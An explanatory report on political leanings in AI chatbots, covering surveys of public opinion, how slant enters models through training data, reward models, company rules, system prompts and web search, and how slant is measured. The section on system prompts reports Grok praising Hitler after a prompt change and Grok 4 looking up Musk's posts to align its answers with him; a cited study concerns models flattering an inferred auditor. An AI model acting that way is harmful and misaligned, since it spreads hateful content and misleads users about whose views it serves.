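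These judgments seem to depend a good deal on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence under Trump that the government would regulate AI effectively, down from 70% under President Biden in 2024. Among Democrats, the share rose from 54% to 74%. Views of AI companies have also split by party since 2024, and Axios (2026) reported that more Republicans than Democrats had warmed to AI itself over the past year.

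Even so, neither party is widely trusted on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on the issue, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side would do better. Democrats led on trust by nine points in Navigator's poll and by two points in AP-NORC's. The difference may be partly due to the answer options, because AP-NORC let people say they trusted both parties equally, and nearly two in ten did.

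These survey results don't show what people want a chatbot to say. A voter who tells a pollster that the government should play a role in AI could have in mind something like Colorado's first AI law or Trump's order against "woke AI".

### How an AI system should behave

Polls that ask Republicans and Democrats outright whether an AI system should be neutral, share their values or refuse political questions are very hard to find, though a few have come close.

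In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how much they trusted AI to make unbiased decisions. Of these, 32% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, and 56% trusted it not much or not at all. But the 56% would include both people who think AI is biased against conservatives and people who think it is biased against Black people.

Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a survey of 1,000 people in March 2026, reported that 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for. The party difference is small. These results don't show what respondents think a chatbot should do when somebody asks for that help. An uncomfortable voter might want it to refuse, or might be happy for it to compare the candidates' records for other people.

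The richest evidence on how people want AI to behave comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. Before chatting with any models, each person imagined giving an AI a set of core principles and wrote a few sentences on how it should and shouldn't behave. Many polls only let people choose from the pollster's list, a weakness this method avoids.

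Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the 1,500 answers by the values people mentioned. Their largest categories, and the ones most relevant to politics, include these:

| What people wrote about | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Wanted the opposite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendliness and care | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Protection from danger | 319 | 10 | 0 |
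| Equality and social justice | 173 | 4 | 0 |
| Guardrails (limits on what the AI will say or do) | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users, including through bias | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Almost half of people (49%) asked for truthfulness, and no more than a quarter asked for any other value. The answers were short, averaging 40 words, and people often don't ask for what they take for granted, so the 12% who mentioned equality are not the only ones who care about it. Sorting the answers also required judgment. When a second person independently coded a tenth of them, the two coders agreed only moderately (a score of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

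Most people who wanted truthfulness wrote only words like "factual" or "accurate". Among those who explained what they meant, some wanted the AI to collect every side's case and let them decide, while others wanted it to rely on expert consensus or peer-reviewed research. A few wanted facts that other people would rather not hear, and one told the AI to "reject political correctness if it hinders knowledge".

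These instructions can conflict, for example when a user asks whether the death penalty deters murder. An AI told to present all sides would give the arguments for and against. One told to follow expert consensus would say that the National Academy of Sciences found the evidence inconclusive, and might stop there. One built to resist political correctness might treat the Academy's caution as an evasion. Each of the three people who wrote these rules could sincerely call the other two answers untruthful.

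People openly disagreed about guardrails. Some wanted the AI to avoid hateful or harmful material, while others called limits "censorship" or objected to protecting people's feelings. Some people with mixed views were writers whose own fiction an AI had flagged.

People also meant different things by "unbiased". Almost everyone who mentioned influence wanted the AI not to push its views on users, and many asked for it to be neutral or impartial. But when they named the bias they objected to, some cited a "woke/liberal" viewpoint and others a "white male eurocentric viewpoint". A developer who corrected for the first complaint could easily make the second one worse.

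These people can't be assigned to parties from the PRISM data, because Kirk and colleagues asked about age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion and several other things, but not about party or ideology. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also had no political variable to test. They found some sign that men were more negative about guardrails, though the effect disappeared under stricter scoring.

Even if PRISM had asked participants which party they supported, its American sample might have been too small to compare the parties. The minimum size for that sample was 300 people. If 11% of them mentioned guardrails, as in the whole dataset, that would be 33 people, or fewer than 20 for each party. A reliable comparison would need a much larger American survey.

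PRISM contains one result close to the missing poll question. Kirk and colleagues had people rate the importance of various AI qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread. Alignment with the user's values averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides (a standard deviation of 26). So people disagreed a lot about how important it is for AI to share their values, and that disagreement may or may not follow party lines.

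People's survey answers are also an imperfect guide to which AI responses they prefer. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities people called important beforehand and the reasons they gave for preferring particular answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read 50 of the conversations and found two in which the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed factually correct replies as propaganda, but might well have asked for truthfulness in the survey.

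### Why agreement on words can hide disagreement on cases

Toscano and Stone showed voters a statement by Pope Leo XIV without naming him. In it, he called on AI's builders to cultivate "moral discernment" and make systems that reflect justice, solidarity and "a genuine reverence for life". Sixty percent agreed with it, more than with any other statement in the survey.

Suppose a pregnant woman asks a chatbot where she can get an abortion. An opponent of abortion might think reverence for life forbids the chatbot to name a clinic. A supporter of abortion rights might think the same reverence requires a quick, accurate answer, because a delay could endanger the woman's health. Both could agree with the Pope's sentence without misunderstanding it, since it doesn't specify whose life is at stake or what reverence requires. A poll asking whether the chatbot should name a clinic would probably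 divide them.

Many polls also let people avoid trade-offs. AP-NORC's respondents rated each government priority separately, so one person could call both protecting workers and promoting innovation very important. Those goals conflict when a new AI system would replace a thousand truck drivers. Similarly, nearly everyone wants an AI to be both accurate and kind, but these aims conflict when an accurate answer would hurt somebody.

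For *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), researchers asked people whether they agreed with values, rights and duties that the language model GPT-4 had generated as ones that might bear on particular situations. One generated claim was that a duty to protect life covers giving food or shelter to a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851. Of the 17 liberals who judged this claim, 16 agreed, compared with 7 of 17 conservatives, though few people of either ideology would reject a duty to protect life in general.

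The samples are tiny, and the study appears to include this example because its gap was so wide, so it doesn't show how often such gaps occur. The cause of the gap is also unclear. Some conservatives may have thought the duty to obey the law outweighed the duty to protect life. Others may have pictured an ordinary criminal, whereas a reader who knows the history would probably think of someone escaping slavery. In that case, the two groups were partly judging different situations, and a sentence of background might have brought them closer.

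People who disagree about a general term can also agree about particular cases. Voters in both parties support making companies pay when a chatbot harms a child, even though "regulation" sounds like a Democratic cause. Support also varies with the harm. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 70% wanted major penalties if an AI talked a depressed teenager into suicide, and 43% wanted them if it gave a student wrong answers. The same may be true of "neutral", since Stray and colleagues found that balanced answers lost less than 10% in approval compared with one-sided ones. People who disagree about what neutrality means might still accept the same 150-word answer on the death penalty.

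## How an AI system acquires a political leaning

A political leaning can enter a chatbot at five points: the text the model learns from, the ratings that shape its answers, the company's written rules, the system prompt, and the pages it retrieves when it searches the web. The evidence is better for some than others. Outsiders can inspect training text and rating data only when a developer releases them, so the most careful studies use small open models, and applying their results to ChatGPT or Claude involves some guesswork.

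### The text a model learns from

Opinions common in the pretraining text should also be common in what the model writes. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training data of the OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia model families. They took about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

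| Dataset | Stage of training | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example answers (OLMo 3) | Instruction tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
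| Preference data (OLMo 3) | Preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than nine in ten documents had no political leaning. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the imbalance was largest in the small datasets used to teach a model how to answer. The real imbalance may be larger, because the method used to sort the documents missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones when tested on news articles that people had labeled.

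Brookings attributes the lean partly to training data from Reddit, whose users are mostly on the left, and from Wikipedia. These sources probably explain only part of it, since the largest share of pretraining text comes from general web scrapes. Left-leaning documents often discuss minority rights, affordable housing and renewable energy, while right-leaning ones often discuss taxes, Christianity and gun laws. A developer who used equal amounts of each could therefore still end up with few conservative arguments about transgender rights.

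Ceron and colleagues had each model agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They varied the wording and instructions and repeated each version, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. They then compared the models' positions in eight policy areas with those in the training documents and found an average correlation of 0.88, out of a maximum of 1. OLMo 3 already leaned in the same direction before instruction tuning or preference training.

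Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't isolate the effect of the text. Each correlation has only eight points, and the pretraining datasets were so similar (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. A proper test would train the same model twice on different political mixtures and compare the results. "Law and order", the policy area closest to the death penalty, also showed the weakest lean in most of the datasets and in the models. It is therefore doubtful that the text alone explains an answer like the one from Alibaba's model.

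### Raters and reward models

The model that scores answers in preference training is called the reward model. Developers also limit how far the assistant can move, in pursuit of high scores, from what it would have written before. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the idealized result:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ a constant

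The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how strongly the reward pulls the assistant away from its earlier habits.

Suppose a model argues against the death penalty 60% of the time and for it 40% of the time. If the reward model scores the first answer one point higher and β is 1, the odds go from 1.5 to 1 to about 4 to 1, so the model now argues against it 80% of the time. Starting from an even split, the same difference in reward would have raised the share only to 73%. Mild leans in the text and the ratings therefore combine to produce a strong one.

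The ratings depend on who gives them. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 social media posts. More conservative raters were less likely to call anti-Black posts racist (a correlation of −0.44) and more likely to find harmless posts in African American English offensive. The writer of one anti-Black post asked why there was no white history month, and some conservatives may have thought this a fair question. Raters' attitudes towards race and hate speech predicted these judgments somewhat better than their politics did.

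Sap and colleagues were interested in filters for abusive posts. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closer to the way companies train assistants. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Conservatives rated the answers 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, but politics made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity, helpfulness or stereotyping.

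Ali and colleagues then tuned seven models twice, once on liberals' ratings and once on an equal number from conservatives. The versions tuned on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings. Since the two versions differed only in whose ratings they learned from, this is good evidence that raters' politics can change a model. But the result concerns emotional tone, as judged by another language model, and doesn't show which side the models would take on abortion. Raters with the same politics also disagreed with one another a great deal.

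*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels of three language models with those of human raters on four sets of online comments and emails. The models didn't consistently agree more with any gender, racial or educational group, and even the largest differences were small. The data didn't include the raters' politics, however, so the study doesn't show whether AI raters avoid a partisan tilt.

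A reward model can also lean left when its training data includes no ratings of political statements. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

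They then trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets: science questions, everyday facts, claims drawn from Wikipedia, and questions that tend to elicit false answers. Before training, they removed the little political material they could find, about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others. They trained models of three sizes on each dataset, and the models leaned left in eleven of the twelve combinations. The larger models usually leaned further left.

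Fulay and colleagues tested whether writing style explained the lean. A reward model might penalize both false and conservative statements, for instance, if both used the word "not" more often. They trained a much simpler model that could detect only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean on only one of the four datasets, the everyday facts written by other language models, and they left the cause open.

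Later work suggests that some of the leaning comes from pretraining. Christian and colleagues used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The same developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest. They found the same general pattern across ten public reward models and traced it to the pretrained models underneath. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference was hard to remove.

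All the truthfulness models in the 2024 study started from Pythia, which was trained on The Pile, a dataset with about five left-leaning documents for every two right-leaning ones. Training for truth may have brought out a lean that was already there. But Christian and colleagues, who measured values rather than party slant, got results that don't match the usual political camps. The Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based ones ranked words about care, loyalty and purity higher. Each group mixed moral foundations that researchers associate with liberals and conservatives.

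Findings about model size also conflict. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) covered seven models in 14 languages and reported that larger ones leaned further towards the libertarian left. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), Haller, Vamvas and colleagues found that larger models generally had smaller bias scores. They used a different test, which may explain the conflicting results.

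### Before and after training

Putting the same questions to a model before and after these later stages shows more directly what they do. In the best-known early result, from 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that preference training moved models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that the tuned models reflected older and religious people less well. Fulay and colleagues add that the untuned models in that study had tended to lean right. OLMo 3 leaned left from the start, so the starting point seems to vary.

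In *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (2025), Neuman, Coleman and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning (their term for the training that follows pretraining) generally increases a liberal lean. They gave twelve questionnaires to two versions of one small Llama model, one fine-tuned and one not. The fine-tuned version scored more liberal by an average of 11% of each scale's range.

That average depends heavily on one questionnaire, a scale of sexist attitudes, on which the tuned model moved left by 95% of the range. The average shift across the other eleven scales is about 3%. The model moved right on four of the twelve, including the one for party identification.

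The untuned model also gave a combination of answers that is hard to imagine from a person. It strongly agreed with every sexist statement on the scale and with a statement that the country needs "a mighty leader" to destroy "radical new ways", yet it scored as far left as possible on Pew's ideology index. It may simply have tended to agree with statements or to pick a particular option.

Neuman and colleagues also asked seven chatbots to estimate how much fine-tuning had shifted their answers, and their estimates again averaged 11%. This match is weak support because chatbots have no record of their own training.

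Untuned models can answer survey questions strangely, so Haller and colleagues showed each model a series of real people's survey answers and let it continue the pattern, which suits an untuned model much better. They found that instruction tuning can change the direction of a model's bias. The effect therefore isn't just a result of the quiz format, but it may not always be a shift to the left, and testing a single Llama model isn't enough to tell how common or how large such shifts are.

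### The companies' written rules

Raters' own politics may matter less than the rules they apply. Neuman and colleagues point out that many raters live outside the West but follow rules written by Western organizations, which instruct them to reward answers that are inclusive and avoid harm. A conservative rater who applied these rules faithfully would produce much the same labels as a liberal one.

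OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model and includes a ranking for instructions that conflict. The two rules in the February 2025 version that matter most for politics, both listed in thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, are "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". The model must also never "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda", according to Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won’t censor viewpoints*. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sums up the company's aim as no political bias "in any direction", with objectivity as the default and the user in control.

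Anthropic's aims are similar. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude’s Constitution* that Claude should by default be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". It should avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should use neutral terms where possible, and offer several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". Operators can change these defaults, so a conservative magazine could presumably have Claude argue for conservative positions. Anthropic says it chose this approach out of respect for users' independence, and argues that refusing to engage with some arguments can be as unfair as arguing more persuasively for one side.

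xAI has taken a more combative line in the system prompts it publishes for Grok. A version from July 2025 told Grok to look for sources representing all parties and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". If a user tried to force a partisan answer or a particular format on a political question, Grok could ignore the restriction and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

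The companies differ most when a user wants something other than a balanced answer. If someone demands a yes or no on whether the death penalty is wrong, Grok's prompt allowed it to refuse to answer in that format, while OpenAI's emphasis on user control suggests giving people more of what they ask for.

All three leave the hard part to judgment. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* called it naive or disingenuous to imply that "important context" can be separated from controversy. For example, if an answer on the death penalty mentions wrongful convictions, opponents will see important context, but supporters may see advocacy. People also disagree about whether there is a "moral consensus" on transgender athletes. Askell and Carlsmith admit that their approach to ethics is "not fully neutral" between philosophical positions.

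Outsiders can't easily tell how much these rules change, because they can't train Claude or ChatGPT without them. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports that Anthropic's training rewards answers the company calls neutral, and that these can include lines about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The Decoder takes this as a concession to the current government. It may be one, but it could also correct an earlier political leaning, and the wording alone doesn't show which.

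Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer political quizzes that its predecessor, Sonnet 4, had regularly answered. Anthropic had evidently changed something, but Brookings could only infer that it had added safeguards.

### System prompts and the Grok episode

System prompts are easier to study because changing one doesn't change the model. Anthropic uses Claude's system prompt to reinforce its training. According to Fortune (2025), the company rewrote the prompt to discourage unsolicited opinions and persuasive rhetoric, and to have Claude describe opposing views well enough that their supporters would accept the descriptions as their own, a standard called the "Ideological Turing Test".

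The best-known case of a prompt changing a chatbot's politics is Grok in July 2025. On 6 July xAI changed the published prompt for the version that replies to people on X, Musk's social network, by adding an instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in replies to users and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction the same day.

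Four days later xAI gave a somewhat different explanation. It said the underlying language model had not changed, but a software update had given Grok some old instructions for 16 hours. These included one that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When users posted extreme material, Grok tended to answer in kind. xAI said it found these lines by experimenting with the instructions.

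If that account is right, the same model expressed very different politics under different instructions, which isolates the effect of the prompt unusually well. But the account comes from the company itself. It also implies that Grok received more than the published prompt, so reading a company's prompt online is an imperfect way to check what its chatbot has been told.

Grok also changed in a quieter way that month. Brookings recounts that a user asked it to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates instead. The New York Times put a set of political questions to Grok's May and July versions and found that more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy.

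Brookings attributes Grok's shift mainly to fine-tuning. The overnight fix looks more like a change of prompt, because retraining usually takes much longer, but xAI could have done both. In Brookings' own tests, Grok had moved right on the Political Compass, a 62-question quiz, but was still classified as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. The other mainstream chatbots did not move meaningfully to the right after the change of government in Washington.

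### What a chatbot finds when it searches

When a chatbot searches the web, it works from the pages it finds as well as the user's question. A narrow choice of sources could therefore give its answer a political slant even if the training and the prompt were balanced.

Truth Search, the chatbot on President Trump's platform Truth Social, is an informal test of whether a chatbot's sources determine its political leaning. It runs on Perplexity, a search-based AI service, and seems to differ from it mainly in its sources. Brookings found that Truth Search cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, and that many of the articles had little to do with the question asked. Even so, its answers placed it left of center on both the economic and social scales of the Political Compass, and Pew's quiz classed it as "outsider left".

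The opinions in Truth Search's answers apparently came from the underlying model, with the conservative outlets providing only the citations. The quizzes may partly explain this, because they ask for agreement with general principles, and such answers depend much less on sources than an account of yesterday's hearing would. Brookings also couldn't isolate the effect of the sources because it had no version of Truth Search with liberal sources for comparison.

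In Grok's case, the choice of sources seems to have mattered more. In July 2025 users noticed that its new version, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians. His opinions could therefore influence its answers without anyone writing them into the model. xAI explained that the model, having no opinion of its own, had searched for what the company or Musk might have said so that it could align itself with them. The company then changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis.

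### Chatbots built for conservative users

Gab went further than Truth Social with its model, Arya. Brookings found that Arya gave conservative answers to almost every quiz question. Pew's quiz put it in its furthest-right category, "faith and flag conservative", and it was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on the Political Compass. When asked to rate the parties out of 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave each 50 or declined.

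When Brookings asked Arya each question three times, its answers varied on 42.5% of them. It also sometimes scrambled the answer options, turning "Strongly agree" into "ly agreeStrong". By June 2026, when the Washington Post tested it, Arya was making left-leaning arguments far more often than right-leaning ones.

Gab may have changed the model between the two tests. But choosing "strongly disagree" from a list is also a much narrower skill than composing an argument about health care. A developer can teach a model to choose such answers with a modest number of examples, while composing an argument draws on all of its training data. If Gab built Arya on a model that another company had pretrained, as small developers usually do, much of the original lean could remain after a small amount of conservative training. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found that a model told to answer as a conservative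 gave answers close to its ordinary ones, which supports this explanation.

Truth Search and Arya suggest that it is much easier to brand a chatbot as conservative than to build one that is. To build one, a company would probably have to pay for a large body of well-argued conservative answers, and perhaps for different pretraining text.

### Distortion, better evidence or good manners

People who agree that many chatbots lean left can still disagree about whether that is a fault.

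Those who call the leaning a distortion can point to OLMo 3's instruction-tuning examples, in which left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by six to one. Probably no one chose that ratio as a fair picture of opinion. The shift away from the views of older and religious people also looks like a failure to represent them.

It is hard to say what a politically undistorted model would be like. Ceron and colleagues don't recommend training on equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing documents, and they warn that giving every opinion equal room could mean including defenses of Nazism. A chatbot that matched majority opinion in the United States would support the death penalty, so it would still have a political leaning.

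Neuman and colleagues object to the word "bias" because they think it confuses prejudice with an honest difference over which principles matter most. They reject the idea that programmers put their own politics into the models, and suggest that the lean emerges from combining an enormous amount of human writing. They compare this process to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules for society without knowing their own race, class or talents. The comparison is too generous to the models. As Neuman and colleagues themselves note, the people who write most of the text are disproportionately urban, educated and Western, and a model trained on their writing still reflects their place in society.

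A second view is that the left-leaning claims are better supported. The best evidence for this is that Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on plain facts, with political content removed, and most of the models still moved left. The view is clearly right on some issues. A model that says human activity is warming the planet is accurate, even if the statement pleases Democrats more than Republicans.

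But the truthfulness models' preferences don't follow the evidence very well. They leaned much further left on labor unions than on climate change, and they preferred the conservative statements on taxes and the death penalty. The facts are unlikely to favor liberals on unions and conservatives on the death penalty, especially since much of the argument about both is over values. Perhaps people on the left write more of the careful, factual prose on the web, so a model rewarded for writing that way picks up some of their opinions. The test for style wouldn't have ruled this out, because it could detect only short runs of words.

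The lean could also be a by-product of teaching a model to be polite and avoid harm. The largest changes in the Llama comparison were on the scales for sexism and right-wing authoritarianism. One item on the sexism scale says that women seek power by controlling men. A rater who cared only about courtesy would mark down a model for agreeing with it, and a model trained on such ratings would score further left on the questionnaire.

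The findings of *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) fit this explanation fairly well. The models it tested leaned left on a Swiss political questionnaire, but when nine of them voted on 48 real referendums, they agreed most with centrist parties. Two voted no on more than 80% of the proposals, progressive and conservative alike. Supporting a referendum proposal usually means accepting a trade-off, which endorsing a kind-sounding principle does not require.

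Politeness can't explain all of the leftward lean, however. Defending free markets isn't rude, yet the tuned Llama model also moved left by 22% of the range on a scale about the fairness of the economic system. The truthfulness models leaned left without any training in politeness. Politeness isn't politically neutral either. Sap and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives take offense at different posts, so a company that trains a model to be polite has to choose whose standards to use.

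The cause of a left-leaning answer probably differs from one issue to another, so the remedy should too. If a company treated every such answer as a distortion, it would make its chatbot less accurate about the climate. But better evidence doesn't obviously explain other left-leaning answers, such as those that favor labor unions.

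## How political slant is measured

Measurements of AI models' leftward lean differ on how large it is and which company's models lean furthest left. Slant means a systematic tendency of a model's answers to favor one political side, by a stated measure. Researchers give models political questionnaires, compare the models' votes with those of politicians and voters, or ask members of the public to rate what the models write. The companies mostly have one AI model grade another.

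### Political questionnaires

The easiest method is to give the model a survey. A researcher sends it statements with a fixed set of options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", converts each answer to a number and averages the numbers.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. All six leaned left on all three. On the Political Compass, scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), the models averaged between −1.23 and −0.42. On 1,540 questions that Pew had asked Americans between 2017 and 2021, each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57–63% of the questions. Many of these questions hardly divide the parties, and on the 293 with the widest party gaps, the share rose to 75–82%.

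A quiz can itself be slanted. Törnberg and Schimmel classified the Political Compass's 62 statements and found 36 that a right-winger would agree with, 20 that a left-winger would, and 6 with no political direction. Someone who mildly agreed with everything would therefore score (36 − 20) ÷ 62, or 0.26 points to the right. Models, like people, tend to agree with statements, so this imbalance probably makes them look less left-wing than they otherwise would.

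The more serious objection is that hardly anybody asks a chatbot to take a political quiz. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models gave substantively different answers when they could reply in their own words. A chatbot that would normally write a balanced answer on the death penalty has to pick a side in a quiz, and its choice may be a poor guide to what users read.

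*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used role-play instead. Each of its 20 scenarios has four stages that press the model progressively harder. In one, about gender and sports, the model plays a parent whose daughter, a team captain, thinks the situation is unfair but is afraid to speak, and the model has to say what is non-negotiable. Three AI judges scored how firmly each answer committed to a stance, from 0 to 5. The average was 3.08 for direct political questions and 4.47 in the scenarios. Seven of the eight models leaned left. Grok scored near the center, but its answers varied widely between scenarios.

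The judges were a weak point because they gave a deliberately balanced answer a score of about 15 on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The seven left-leaning models scored between 25 and 39, so a good part of their apparent lean may come from the judges. The scenarios are richer than a quiz, but they also require the model to commit to a position, so they are not much closer to ordinary use.

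### Comparison with legislators, judges and voters

A quiz score of −1.1 means little without other scores to compare it with. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put models on the same scale as people with known voting records or survey answers. Their study began with 31 models and now covers 43. They told each model to act as a member of the House of Representatives and vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions from 2007 onwards, then as a Supreme Court justice deciding 1,749 cases, and then as a voter answering 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 people. Statistical methods then placed models and people who gave similar answers close together.

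The result depended on the comparison group. Compared with members of Congress, most models fell between the two parties on the main partisan dimension, though they were liberal on a second dimension concerning civil rights. Compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and even the most conservative were only slightly to the right of the average "weak Democrat", a person who identifies with the party but not strongly.

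The order of some models also changed between the two comparisons. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most conservative in the comparison with Congress and among the most liberal in the comparison with voters. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE showed the opposite pattern. A ranking of models from left to right may therefore hold only for the test that produced it.

Aldahoul and colleagues emphasize that a moderate average can hide strong positions on single issues. Mistral Large, for instance, took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. A user who asks about one of these issues gets the model's position on that issue, not its average.

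They conclude that the models appear moderate because strong liberal and conservative positions cancel out. But their figures suggest that little cancels out when the models are compared with voters. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

Their measure of consistency points the same way. They scored each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1, and calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. With only those two values,

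variance = 1 − (average answer)²

The variance is 0 when every answer is on one side and 1 when the answers split evenly. The models averaged 0.60, strong partisans 0.61 and the median voter 0.79. A variance of 0.60 means about 82% of the answers are on one side, compared with about 73% for a variance of 0.79. The typical model is therefore about as one-sided as a strong partisan, and more one-sided than most voters.

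The main weakness of the method is that it asks models to play a role. Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether this affected the answers by rewording the instruction and by removing the role, and the answers stayed fairly similar (an agreement score of about 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But when they asked models to answer as a language model, several declined to take positions. This instruction is the closest to ordinary use, because people who open ChatGPT know they are asking a language model.

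### Ratings by users

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, which supplied the Alibaba answer on the death penalty, measured slant by having Americans judge the models' answers. Harrison reports that Hall objected to quizzes because they don't resemble the way people use these tools. So the researchers had 24 models from eight companies answer 30 political questions in ordinary prose, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship. Americans then compared answers head to head, without knowing which model had written them. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments, or about 18 each.

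On 18 of the 30 questions, raters saw nearly all of the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies. Democrats perceived a milder one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, followed by those of Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises unbiased answers. Google's had the weakest, a quarter of OpenAI's. Across all raters, the average slants for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

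The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive evidence, because most of the time Democrats saw a slant towards their own side. Readers who judge by their own position tend to see answers they agree with as neutral, so Democrats would be likely to miss such a slant.

The researchers also tested a remedy by instructing the models to take a neutral stance. Raters found the new answers less biased, better in quality and more trustworthy. The neutral answers used words like "complex" and "balance" more often. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. These results are encouraging for developers because the change needs no retraining, but they might partly show that people like a careful tone. Hall also points out that neutral answers can favor the status quo. For example, an answer that weighs both sides of abolishing the death penalty without taking a position gives no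 reason to change the law.

Ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and they quickly become outdated. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reported that raters judged Grok the most left-wing of the models released by late summer 2025. He thinks AI could eventually replace the raters, but told Harrison that it couldn't yet predict their perceptions accurately. Stray and colleagues also use human raters, but ask whether people on each side approve of an answer rather than whether it is politically slanted.

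### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's evaluation, published in October 2025, consists of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic comes in five versions, which run from a heated liberal wording through a neutral one to a heated conservative wording. An AI model grades the answers for five faults:

- giving a political opinion as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side
- amplifying the user's slant
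- dismissing the user's view
- refusing without good reason

Most quizzes don't test whether a chatbot stays balanced when the user's prompt is heated. OpenAI reported that its models were close to objective on neutral prompts but less so on heated ones, especially heated liberal ones. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any political bias. That percentage is of all answers, including those about recipes and spreadsheets, so it doesn't measure how often a question about abortion gets a slanted reply.

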